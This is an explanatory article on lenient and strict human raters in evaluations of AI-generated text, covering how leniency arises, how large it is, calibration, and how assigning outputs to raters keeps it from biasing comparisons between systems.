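# Lenient and strict raters in human evaluation of AI-generated text: detection, calibration and score adjustment

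## Rating scales, raters and leniency

In human evaluation of AI-generated text, people read what a language model has written and judge how good it is, often on a rating scale. Each rater gives a text a number from a short ordered range, such as 1 to 5. Researchers who work on language models call this number a Likert rating. Some raters are consistently more generous than others, giving a 4 where another rater gives the same text a 3, and this difference affects the scores used to compare models.

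*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts. Likert scales appeared in 22 percent of the papers and other numeric scales in 21 percent; the rest mostly used yes-or-no judgments or a choice between two texts. The evaluations were usually small, with a median of three raters and 170 scored samples among the papers that reported these numbers. If three raters share the work equally, one rater's leniency or strictness affects a third of the ratings.

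### A coherence rating and what becomes of it

A learner of English asked on an internet forum why the proverb "All that glitters is not gold" has "is" and not "are". GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answered that the phrase is an idiom and that its verb is in the "historic present". The answer reads smoothly but misses the question, which was about singular and plural. In *ELQA*, Behzad, Schneider and colleagues (2023) had human raters score answers like this one twice, on a slider from 1 to 5. The first score was for fluency and coherence, meaning whether the text had the grammar and structure of a good answer, whatever its content. The second was for correctness and completeness. One rater might give the GPT-3 answer a 5 for coherence because every sentence follows from the last, while another might give it a 4 because the ending repeats the middle.

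Written guidelines only partly limit this freedom. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reprints the instructions OpenAI gave to 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 1 to 7. For coherence, 1 means the summary is impossible to understand, 4 means mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to understand, and 7 means it is perfectly clear. The instructions give no anchors (descriptions that fix the meaning of a point on the scale) for 2, 3, 5 and 6. Definitions of coherence also vary. A scoring prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) defines it by structure and organisation, with ideas in logical order, while the OpenAI raters were told to focus mainly on how easy the summary was to understand.

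A system (the language model under evaluation, or one version of it) is scored by averaging the ratings of each text and then averaging across all its texts. For *RAVEL* (2026), an evaluation of how well language models write, researchers hired 36 writing experts. Two experts each scored all nine texts for a given instruction, and the mean of their scores became each text's final score. In the English-language study, Behzad and colleagues had at least two raters score each of 375 answers. The average for coherence was 4.84 for GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt, 4.47 for a version of GPT-3 trained further on a thousand forum answers, and 3.89 for Google's T5 model. The best human answers averaged 4.83. The best and worst of the three models are 0.95 points apart, slightly less than the one point by which two raters can differ on a single text.

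People use average ratings to make decisions. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, wanted scores they could use to decide whether a translation system was good enough to put into use, and they report that Microsoft also bases decisions to ship on human scores. Developers also use human ratings to train models. Increasingly, researchers who use one language model to judge another's output check the judge against human ratings. If those ratings are wrong, a judge that makes the same errors will appear accurate. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large language-processing conference, that used both human and model judges for the same quality was 4 percent in 2023, 30 percent in 2024 and 12 percent in 2025.

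Some of these decisions require only a ranking, such as which of two systems is better. Others require an absolute score to determine whether a system meets a set standard. Leniency affects these two kinds of decision quite differently.

### Leniency and severity

A lenient rater consistently scores the same outputs higher than other raters do, and a severe (or strict) rater consistently scores them lower. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles on personnel ratings in *Rating the Ratings* and found at least three definitions of leniency. Some researchers called raters lenient if their scores exceeded what the work deserved, which requires knowing what it deserved. Others treated any average above the middle of the scale as leniency. That assumes the average employee is mediocre, but Saal and colleagues point out that employers try hard to prevent this through hiring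 and training. The assumption also fails for a good language model, whose outputs may merit 4s and 5s. The third definition, used here, is a difference in level between raters, and it assumes the least.

Leniency defined by comparing raters with one another has no natural zero. If all the raters on a project are generous, only a reference score, fixed in advance by experts or a consensus, can reveal it. The differences between raters don't depend on where the zero is set, though. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark the same student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000, and measured their severity first against human scores and then against the models' own common average. Both methods gave the same order of judges from strict to lenient and the same 219-point gap between the strictest and the most lenient.

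A simple model captures all this:

score = quality of the output + leniency of the rater + random error

Leniency is a positive number for generous raters and a negative one for strict raters. Random error is whatever remains, such as a lapse of attention or an arbitrary choice between 3 and 4. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, present the older formula of test theory, which has only a true score and an error, so the error term includes both an examiner's strictness and lapses of attention. Giving the rater a separate term makes it possible to correct for leniency. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, do this in a more careful model, which subtracts both rater severity and question difficulty. It also treats ratings as ordered categories, whereas the simple sum assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from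 4 to 5.

Suppose two raters score three answers, P, Q and R, and rater B is exactly one point more lenient than rater A.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.0 |

Both raters rank Q first, R second and P last, and each puts two points between Q and P. Their scores correlate perfectly even though they never give the same item the same score, which is one reason to interpret agreement statistics with care. A constant difference between raters doesn't change a ranking if each rater has scored everything in it. But if a system must average 3.5 to be released, it fails on rater A's scores and passes on rater B's. And if A had scored one system and B another of equal quality, B's system would look one point better.

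Sunkavalli's model judges are a large-scale case of this. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56, yet some judges were two hundred points apart on the same essays. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, distinguishes relative error, which comprises the differences that change the rank order, from absolute error, which also includes those that move all scores up or down together. When every rater scores everything, constant leniency adds only to absolute error.

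More data also affects the two error terms differently. Suppose a rater's random error is typically 0.8 points, and leniency in the rater pool typically differs from the pool's average by 0.4 (both figures are invented). Over 170 outputs, the random part of the rater's average shrinks to 0.8 divided by the square root of 170, or about 0.06, but the leniency stays at 0.4 however many outputs the rater scores. Adding raters does help, but slowly. The average leniency of three raters drawn from that pool still typically differs from the pool's average by 0.4 divided by the square root of 3, or about 0.23.

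The model gives each rater one fixed leniency value, but a rater's leniency can vary. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists "differential leniency" as a separate effect, in which a rater is generous to some of the things under review and not to others. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish saw signs of it in the OpenAI summaries, where the same rater's estimated severity varied from one system to the next, although many of their estimates rest on few ratings. The top of the scale also limits how much leniency can show. If the highest score is 5, a rater one point more lenient than A cannot give a 6 to an answer that A scores 5, so the difference between them shrinks for good outputs. Most of the OpenAI raters gave the highest score readily, especially for accuracy and coherence.

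### Inconsistency, centrality and halo

Random inconsistency is the rater error most easily confused with leniency, because both make two raters disagree. The economist Edgeworth separated the two in *Problems in Probabilities* (1890), using 400 English compositions that two examiners had each marked. The root-mean-square difference between their marks was 67, and one examiner was about 20 marks more generous throughout. Removing that constant gap lowers the difference only to 64 (√(67² − 20²)), so the gap explained very little of the disagreement on any one composition, though it was nearly a tenth of the average mark of 227. Edgeworth doubted that the gap should count at all in a competitive examination, since it raises every candidate alike and leaves their order unchanged, whereas the remaining differences do change the order. Even one careful examiner contributes to that kind of error.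 A Mrs Bryant marked forty geometry papers again after some weeks, and her new marks differed from her earlier ones by 12 percent.

Centrality is the habit of staying near the middle of the scale. If three outputs deserve a 1, a 3 and a 5, a rater with this habit might give them 2, 3 and 4. The average is still 3, so the rater looks neither lenient nor strict, but the distance between the best and the worst output has halved. Adding or subtracting a constant cannot restore it. The opposite habit, extremity, stretches the distances between scores. Saal and colleagues use the broader term "restriction of range" when a rater bunches all scores away from the middle, for example around a generous 4. A rater can also combine centrality with strictness, as did one of the 15 OpenAI raters, who was stricter than most and unusually likely to stay near the middle.

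Halo is the tendency to let one overall impression of an output influence its scores on separate criteria. For example, a rater who notices that the explanation in the GPT-3 answer about the proverb is wrong may also mark down its coherence, although the instructions were to ignore the content. A rater who likes the fluent prose may score its correctness too generously. Halo is hard to prove from the scores alone. In the OpenAI data, scores for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality rose and fell together closely. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of such consistency with a maximum of 1, averaged 0.85. Halo would produce this pattern, but so would summaries that are good or bad on every criterion.

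### What calibration means for raters

Rater calibration means bringing people's use of a scale into line. Writers on evaluation use the word for both a discussion and a set of shared items. In machine learning, however, a calibrated model is usually one whose stated probabilities match its record, so that about 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right.

In a calibration round, raters score the same few outputs independently, compare the results, discuss disagreements and agree how to apply the guidelines from then on. Mei and colleagues did this with the five people who coded their 284 papers. After an introductory meeting, everyone coded the same ten papers alone. The three junior members then went over their differences with the lead authors one by one, and the team tightened ambiguous definitions. Agreement on a new set of five papers reached 73 percent.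 *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also mentions pilot work and group discussion to "calibrate annotator interpretations". Its survey of 1,603 papers found that authors often don't report whether raters had any training, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model, so readers of a published comparison may be unable to tell whether a calibration round took place.

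A calibration set is a fixed collection of outputs that every rater scores, without discussion, along with the real work, so that leniency can be measured. Licht and colleagues built one from 1,000 pairs of English sentences on which earlier raters had agreed. If the agreed average for the set is 3.0 and a new rater's average is 3.2, that rater is lenient by 0.2, and they subtract 0.2 from all the rater's other scores. A calibration round tries to change how raters score, while a calibration set is used to adjust their scores afterwards, and a project can use both. Some authors also call their anchors "calibration examples". *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, trained its raters on sample texts with fixed coherence scores of 90, 60 and 35 out of 100.

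### History

Most of this vocabulary is about a century old and comes from people rating other people. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920. Saal and colleagues trace "lenient" to a 1929 paper by Kneeland and "severe" to a 1931 paper by Ford, who also proposed a way to remove both tendencies from the scores. Schools had found the same problem in marking. Meadows and Billington cite Starch and Elliott, who reported in 1912 that teachers gave widely varying marks to the same English script, and then found even wider variation in mathematics, where they had expected less. The problem reached machine translation in the 1990s, when evaluators for DARPA, the American defence research agency, scored translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy, with anchors as loose as "much meaning" for a 3. According to Licht and colleagues, the field's main annual workshop used that scale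 in 2006 but soon switched to ranking systems against one another. It later returned to individual scores, now on a 100-point slider, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of systems. Evaluators of language models also adopted rating scales, mostly without the large, trained and closely supervised rater pools that testing companies maintain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish note that a few unusually lenient or strict raters can change the result in the small temporary pools common in AI work.

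## Why some raters score higher than others

A rater scores a text by forming an impression of how good it is and then converting that impression into one of a few numbers. If we treat the impression as a value between 0 and 100, a five-point scale needs four cut-points in that range, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. Each rater places these cut-points a little differently.

| Score | Rater A's impression | Rater B's impression |
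|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 20 | below 30 |
| 2 | 20 to 40 | 30 to 50 |
| 3 | 40 to 60 | 50 to 70 |
| 4 | 60 to 80 | 70 to 90 |
| 5 | 80 and above | 90 and above |

Raters A and B might both think an answer is worth 62, yet A gives it a 4 and B gives it a 3.

Each of B's cut-points is ten points higher than A's, so B gives a lower score only when an impression falls between one of A's cut-points and the matching one of B's. If impressions range evenly from 0 to 100, that happens for 40 percent of the outputs, and A's average is 0.4 higher. If every impression falls between 60 and 70, A's average is one point higher, and if every impression falls between 70 and 80, the averages are the same. So the leniency an organiser measures on weak outputs may not apply to strong ones.

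Raters can also differ on individual cut-points. A rater who is reluctant to give 1s and 2s has low cut-points at the bottom of the scale and ordinary ones at the top. That rater is lenient only towards bad outputs, which helps the weaker system in a comparison. Centrality means the outermost cut-points are far apart, so 1s and 5s are rare.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) contains a formal version of this account, fitted to human ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

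log(P(c+1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(c)

The left side compares the chance of a score of c+1 with the chance of a score of c. On the right, θ is the summary's quality, ρ is the rater's severity, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and τ(c) is the threshold between the two scores. The rater's cut-point is ρ + δ + τ(c), the quality at which the two scores are equally likely. Raising ρ raises all of a rater's cut-points by the same amount.

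In this version the cut-points are soft, so a rater whose impression falls near one could give the score on either side of it. People do waver like this. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65 percent of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again soon afterwards. Ratings in the middle of the scale were less stable than extreme ones, as expected if a 3 has a cut-point on either side and a 5 has only one.

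The equation's single rater term, ρ, covers two possible causes of strictness. A rater may have high cut-points, or may notice errors that others miss and so form a lower impression of the text.

### What makes a rater lenient or strict

The clearest experiment on ratings of language models concerns raters' expectations. The evidence on vague labels and expertise is weaker because it comes from comparisons between studies or between groups of people. Explanations based on fatigue, pay and the design of the rating page rest mostly on plausible reasoning.

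A label such as "mostly correct" leaves each rater to decide how many errors "mostly" allows. Elangovan and colleagues repeat an example from image labelling in which even the question "Is there a dog in this image?" leaves workers unsure whether the dog must be a real animal, whether half a dog counts, and what to do about a wolf. Theirs is a position paper and doesn't test the effect of vague labels, but Hoyt and Kerns (1999) offer some statistical support in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*. They pooled 79 studies of psychological ratings and found that raters introduced almost no bias when they recorded something explicit, such as how often a behaviour occurred, but substantial bias when they had to infer an attribute. Raters have to infer coherence and helpfulness too.

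Raters' expectations can affect their scores. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT or Claude models after reading a page that described the model accurately, or as a stronger or weaker member of its family. Before using the model, people who expected a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 on average on a seven-point scale, and people who expected a weaker one rated it 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the descriptions must have caused the initial gap. They had no significant effect on the quality of the work that people and models produced together, as scored by GPT-5.

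These participants rated a model as a whole, so we can only infer that single outputs would get higher scores too. I think the inference is reasonable.

Raters who can see which system wrote a text may favour systems with better reputations, even if every rater scores every system. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding the model's identity.

The outputs a rater has already seen can affect later scores. In a contrast effect, a merely adequate answer may look like a 5 after ten garbled ones and like a 3 after ten excellent ones. In anchoring, a rater's first few scores become a reference point, and later scores stay close to them. Elangovan and colleagues advise shuffling the order of outputs because of anchoring, based on general research on human judgment. Both effects are plausible for AI text, but they make one rater look more lenient than another only if the two see different outputs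 or a different order.

**Expertise.** Raters can only mark down errors they notice. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers and professional translators to score the same English-to-German translations from 0 to 6. Human translators produced some of the translations, and machine translation systems from 2020 the rest.

| Translations | Crowd workers | Professionals |
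|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Human translation, heavily paraphrased | 5.04 | 4.32 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Weakest machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The crowd workers gave higher scores throughout, by 0.15 points for the best human translation and by 1.16 to 1.53 points for the machine translations. Some of this difference may arise because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise. That can't explain why the crowd workers ranked the best machine above the paraphrased human translation, while the professionals ranked all three human translations above every machine. Lower thresholds for each score would not alone have changed the order, so the two groups must have formed different impressions of the translations. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of expertise, since crowd workers and professionals may also differ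 in how much care they take.

The same problem probably arises with facts, because current language models write so fluently. A rater who has never heard of the historic present may well accept GPT-3's explanation of the proverb about glitter and gold. Psychologists have found that people tend to believe statements that are easy to process, and Elangovan and colleagues argue that raters therefore mistake fluency for truth. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals used such impressionistic rating scales to judge whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

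Survey researchers use the term response style for a person's tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question, for example by avoiding the ends of a scale. In *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020), Gantt, Kane and White tested whether such habits could explain disagreement over a simpler task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained models to predict each person's answers in two datasets, with 507 and 1,108 annotators. One model gave each annotator a personal adjustment to the answer, much like a leniency term. A more flexible model also let annotators differ in how they interpreted the sentences.

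Adjusting for each annotator improved predictions considerably, and making the models more flexible brought no reliable further gain. This suggests that the annotators mostly understood the sentences the same way but used the response scale differently. Gantt and colleagues concede that their models may have missed the features that people interpret differently. Personal taste can also affect judgments of an essay more than judgments of an inference.

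Response styles may also differ between countries, which would matter for an international rater pool. But a gap between two national groups could equally come from differences in language skills or in what people want from an answer. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cautions against treating group differences as fixed traits because they also depend on the scale, so people who look generous on a 0–5 scale may not look generous on a 0–100 scale.

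Working conditions may affect how leniently raters score, though the effects suggested here are guesses. Raters paid per item have a reason to hurry, so they may miss errors and score too high. Tired raters might do the same, or might lose patience and score too low. A slider that starts in the middle could keep scores there. In personnel work, supervisors are often suspected of avoiding low marks because they have to face the employee afterwards. Raters of anonymous machine output don't have to face anyone, so they may be less reluctant, though some will still avoid a 1 if they have to justify it in writing.

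### How large the differences are

*Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) cites Hoyt and Kerns's finding that raters account for 37 percent of the variance in ratings on average, and for 49 percent when the attribute requires inference. Both figures combine raters' different interpretations of the scale with their different opinions of the same target, so they can easily mislead if read as measures of leniency alone. For example, the 49 percent includes a rater's special liking for one particular essay, which isn't leniency.

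The share of rater variance that comes from overall leniency, rather than from differences over particular items, varies a good deal between studies. A published *Correction* (2025) to a study of interactions between parents and teenagers lists the two separately. For average warmth, differences in raters' overall leniency made up 4.6 percent of the variance, and differences over particular pairs of people 25.7 percent. In an earlier study in the same table, the shares were 7.1 and 5.3 percent. Leniency was thus about a seventh of the combined rater variance in the parent-teenager study and more than half in the earlier one.

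Medicine has some of the best data on leniency because doctors have long complained about strict "hawks" and lenient "doves" among their examiners. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, analysed a British clinical examination in which two examiners watched the same candidate with the same patient and marked independently. The data covered 1,259 examiners and 10,145 candidates. Examiners differed even though every mark, from Clear Fail to Clear Pass, had a written anchor. About 12 percent of the systematic variance came from examiners' leniency or strictness, 87 percent from the candidates and 1 percent from the tasks. Strictness followed a bell curve, with no separate groups of hawks and doves.

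Examiners' strictness was fairly stable. Among examiners who had seen at least 200 candidates, estimates from earlier and later sittings correlated at 0.60. Yet McManus and colleagues could not say why some were stricter. Sex and age made no significant difference. Examiners who had seen more candidates were slightly stricter, but the correlation was only 0.08, and strict examiners may have volunteered more often. Examiners from ethnic minorities were also slightly stricter, for reasons the study could not establish. Personality was another possible explanation, but nobody had measured it. On this evidence, an organiser can predict little about a rater's leniency from their background and will have to measure it.

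The percentages differ widely between examinations. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication skills test in which examiners' leniency accounted for 44 percent of the variability in scores and students' ability for only 10.3 percent. These percentages depend on how much the candidates differ in ability as well as how much the examiners differ in leniency. If the candidates in the British examination had varied half as much in ability, the same examiners would have accounted for about 35 percent of the systematic variance instead of 12. Evaluations of language models often compare systems of similar quality, so modest differences in raters' leniency can also account for a large share of the variance in their scores.

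A rater's strictness affects the final result less when more raters contribute to it. Correcting the British marks for examiner strictness would have changed the outcome for about 4 percent of candidates. *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, a later study of the same examination, explains that the effect was small partly because ten examiners assessed each candidate, which diluted the influence of any one strict or lenient examiner. The language-model papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed used a median of three raters, and with so few, each rater's strictness or leniency is diluted much less.

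Trained raters can differ widely in strictness. In Eckes's data from a test of German as a foreign language, 29 experienced and regularly monitored teachers scored essays by 1,359 people. The strictest and most lenient raters were 4.26 units apart on the logarithmic scale of the equation above. For the same essay, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores were about 70 times the strictest rater's. Most pairs of raters were closer than this.

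Counting errors instead of giving an overall score leaves less room for interpretation, but raters still differ. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark each error as major or minor, then converted the marks into penalty points. They describe the six Chinese-to-English raters as within 30 percent of the mean and the six English-to-German raters as within 20 percent, although the strictest English-to-German rater was 23 percent above it. Raters with similar totals could also apply different standards. Two of the English-to-German raters averaged 1.79 and 1.76 penalty points per segment, but one was more lenient on accuracy and often marked awkward style, a category the other barely used.

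Findings for machine-written text range from large disagreement to almost none. In *PerSum*, Parvandeh, Lahiri and Boroumand (2016) had three judges score the same 200 machine summaries of Persian news on a scale of 1 to 7. The judges' averages were 4.51, 4.61 and 4.84, so their leniency differed by a third of a point at most. But their scores correlated only weakly, at 0.12 to 0.35. They disagreed mainly about which summaries were good, which adjusting for leniency could not correct. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, a study of student essays, estimated that half of all scores were off by 2 points or more, and that accounting for rater bias would reduce this error by only half a point.

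In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 model responses and agreed almost perfectly. Their scores correlated at 0.967 on average. A measure of absolute agreement, which falls when raters differ in leniency, was 0.996 for the nine together, or roughly 0.96 for a single rater, so the raters can have differed very little in leniency. Raters who agree can still all be lenient. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed significantly but their scores bunched at the lenient end.

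### Misreadings, habits and values

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about painkillers, and most raters give the answer a 4 but three give it a 3. One of the three wrongly believes the guidelines require a deduction for missing sources. Another agrees with the majority about the answer's quality but saves 4s for answers that impress. The third, a nurse who has seen overdoses, thinks leaving out the maximum dose makes an answer worse than the other raters realise.

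Clearer guidelines should fix the first score of 3. The second reflects a habit of scale use, like the differences Gantt and colleagues found, and an organiser can subtract it if it is consistent. Subtracting the nurse's strictness, however, would discard information about the answer. McManus and colleagues mention a similar explanation for hawks and doves, that strict examiners are thinking of future patients and lenient ones of the candidate in front of them. Whether to train raters out of such differences depends on whose judgment the evaluation is meant to represent.

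Scores alone only partly distinguish these cases. A habit tends to affect all of a rater's scores, while a misreading affects only those where the misread rule applies, and a difference in values only those where the value matters. The last two can therefore look identical in the data. Explaining the rule to the raters is a better test, because the one who misread it will probably change the score and the nurse probably won't.

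## Assigning outputs to raters so that leniency does not favour a system

Organisers can rarely find raters who are all equally lenient, but how they assign outputs to raters determines whether differences in leniency distort a comparison between systems or cancel out.

Over many outputs, the random error in the scores mostly averages out. A system's average score is then its true average plus the average leniency of its raters, where each rater counts in proportion to the share of the system's ratings they gave. For two systems, A and B, subtracting B's average from A's gives

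observed difference = true difference + sum over raters of (share of A's ratings − share of B's ratings) × leniency

A rater who gives the same share of both systems' ratings adds nothing to the sum, however lenient they are. One very lenient rater could give 90 percent of each system's ratings without favouring either. Making every rater more lenient by the same amount also leaves the sum unchanged, because each system's shares add up to 1.

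Suppose A's outputs truly average 3.6 and B's 3.8. One rater adds 0.4 to every score and the other subtracts 0.4.

| Assignment | A's average | B's average | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater scores all of A, strict rater all of B | 4.0 | 3.4 | A ahead by 0.6 |
| Each rater scores half of A and half of B | 3.6 | 3.8 | B ahead by 0.2 |
| Lenient rater scores 60% of A and 40% of B, strict rater the rest | 3.68 | 3.72 | B ahead by 0.04 |

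The top row is a nested design, in which different raters score different systems, and it reverses the true order. The middle row is a crossed design, in which every rater scores outputs from every system, and it recovers the true gap. The imbalance in the bottom row removes four-fifths of the gap, even though it looks harmless. If the lenient rater scored 62.5 percent of A's outputs and 37.5 percent of B's, the systems would tie.

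Rating more outputs would not reduce the bias, because it depends on the share of each system's outputs that each rater scores. In the nested design, a thousand extra ratings would only make the wrong system's lead more statistically significant. Nested designs can also arise by accident, for example when one team scores the old version of a model in January and another team scores the new version in March.

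### Crossing raters with systems

In a fully crossed design, every rater scores every system's answer to every question. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used this design, which also lets analysts estimate separately how much scores vary between systems, questions and raters. The design quickly becomes expensive, since five raters, six systems and 100 questions require 3,000 ratings.

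A cheaper version divides the questions among the raters but gives each rater all the systems' answers to any question they receive. Each rater still contributes the same share of every system's ratings, so constant leniency cancels out when the systems are compared. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) compared this arrangement with two others in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They used ratings from professional translators who had marked errors in the output of 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, with three raters for every document. They drew many smaller simulated evaluations from these ratings and checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one evaluation were in the same direction in another.

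Rankings were least stable when any rater could receive any translation. They were much more stable when each rater received equal numbers of translations from every system, though not necessarily of the same documents. Giving one rater every system's version of a document generally worked better still, and in English-to-German it made rankings roughly twice as stable as unconstrained assignment did. A likely reason is that leniency varies with the material. For example, a rater who is strict about legal style marks down legal texts in particular, and the effect cancels out between systems only if that rater sees every system's version of those texts. Freitag and colleagues also found that comparisons were more accurate when the same raters scored the corresponding sentences from different systems.

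Riley and colleagues also found that, for a fixed budget, rankings were more stable when one rater scored each translation than when two raters scored half as many documents. Different raters still scored different documents. Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings in English-to-German, but in English-to-Chinese the rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. The researchers still recommend equal shares, so that no single rater dominates the result. They also acknowledge that a method can give the same ranking every time even if bias makes that ranking wrong.

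Assigning outputs to raters at random favours no system on average, but by chance a lenient rater may still score more of one system's outputs than another's. In the example with two raters, if a coin toss decides who scores each of 100 outputs per system, the bias is typically about 0.06 points, which is tolerable against a true gap of 0.2. If each toss instead assigns a whole document of ten sentences, the typical bias rises to 0.18, because there are only ten tosses per system. It is safer to give each rater the same share of every system's outputs, and then randomise which questions each rater gets and the order in which the answers appear.

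### Long documents

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) ran into this problem in 2019, when it began showing raters whole documents because many translation errors are visible only in context. In 2018, raters had scored single sentences in tasks of 100, and the organisers had put the same proportion from every system into each task so that a harsh or lenient rater would affect all systems equally. With ten or more systems and documents often longer than ten sentences, a task of the same size could no longer cover every system. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) gives an example from the 2019 translations into Lithuanian, where one system appeared in 51 tasks but shared only 23 to 31 of them with each rival.

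WMT tried to remove leniency by converting each score to a z-score, which measures how far it lies from the average of that rater or task. But the average also depends on which systems' translations the task included. Knowles deleted the scores of the human translations and recalculated the rankings of the machines. This should not have changed how the machines compared with one another, but it changed the groups of statistically distinguishable systems in 12 of 25 rankings based on documents, compared with 1 of 21 based on single sentences.

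Shorter extracts help, and in 2022 WMT used extracts of about ten sentences. But some raters scored only about 200 sentences, or 20 extracts, which is too few to cover a dozen systems evenly. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, considered giving each rater every system's version of the same extract but decided against it because raters would tire of reading nearly identical text. Professional raters in Riley and colleagues' study did this with up to 15 systems, so it is at least possible with paid experts. Comparing two or three language models would involve much less repetition.

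If an organiser can't balance the raters across systems, they should at least give every system the same inputs. Inputs differ in difficulty, and a system that happens to get the easy ones gains an advantage that adjusting for leniency won't remove.

### What crossing does not cure

Crossing removes rater leniency from the difference between systems' scores, but not from the scores themselves. If a company reports that its model scored 4.2 out of 5, the 4.2 still includes its raters' average leniency. With three raters from the pool described earlier, whose leniency has a standard deviation of 0.4, that average has a standard error of 0.23. The whole pool would therefore have given the model a score between roughly 3.75 and 4.65, with 95 percent confidence, however many outputs the three raters scored. A pass mark of 4.0 lies well inside that range. To reduce the standard error to 0.1, the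 company would need 16 raters.

Comparisons between studies are even less certain, because each study has its own raters. If two studies each draw three raters from this pool, the difference between their average leniencies has a standard error of 0.33, so a model that scores 0.3 higher in the second study may be no better.

Crossing also does not cancel a rater's harshness towards only one system. In the example, suppose both raters score everything, but the strict one takes an extra 0.4 off every output from B, perhaps because B tends to answer in bullet points, which the rater dislikes. B's average falls by 0.2 and the systems tie, although the design is perfectly balanced. Most of the OpenAI raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they received, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish still estimated that the raters' severity varied, and adjusting for rater effects changed the ranking.

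A crossed design, in which every rater scores both systems, at least shows whether raters differ in how much they favour one system. An analyst can subtract each rater's average for A from the same rater's average for B, which removes the rater's constant leniency, and then compare the differences across raters. If three raters' differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points, B's average advantage is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.06. If the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.7, the average is still 0.2, but the standard error is 0.29 and another three raters might well prefer A.

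This uncertainty about which raters took part is rater sampling error. Many significance tests leave it out because they treat every rating as independent, as though each came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the consequences in simulations based on real ratings. They compared how well two artificial models reproduced human judgments. One model's answers followed the human ratings, and the other's were the same answers with 30 percent altered at random.

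In one of their datasets, 123 people had judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the simulation ignored who gave each rating. It rose to 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters across conversations. For a set of social media comments rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed for a significant result from 500 to 2,500.

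Pandita and colleagues recommend more raters per item, whereas Riley and colleagues recommend one, but their studies set different tasks. Riley and colleagues asked trained professionals to find translation errors and always gave one person all the systems' versions of a document. Pandita and colleagues' raters judged safety and offensiveness, on which people reasonably disagree, and the simulation drew separate raters for the two models and for the human reference. An evaluation of whether people in general find a chatbot's answers acceptable is closer to Pandita and colleagues' study, and it needs many raters.

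Blinding raters to which system wrote an output keeps the system's reputation from affecting the score, but raters can still dislike a style or recognise a model by it. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) combined blinding with partial overlap. Two of four raters scored each consultation, without knowing whether an AI or a human had conducted it and without seeing each other's scores. Each rater received a balanced mix of AI and human consultations. However, one rater scored only the Chinese consultations, so that person's leniency could affect a comparison between Chinese and English scores. Organisers have to balance raters across every comparison they intend to report, including comparisons between languages or topics.

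### Linkage and how much is enough

Sometimes an organiser can't avoid an unbalanced assignment, for example because only some raters speak a language or some leave halfway through. The scores may then need adjusting, which requires estimating how lenient each rater is relative to the others. These estimates depend on linkage, meaning overlap in the outputs the raters scored. If raters X and Y scored no outputs in common and X's average is higher, X may be more lenient or may have received better outputs, and the organiser can't tell which from their scores alone.

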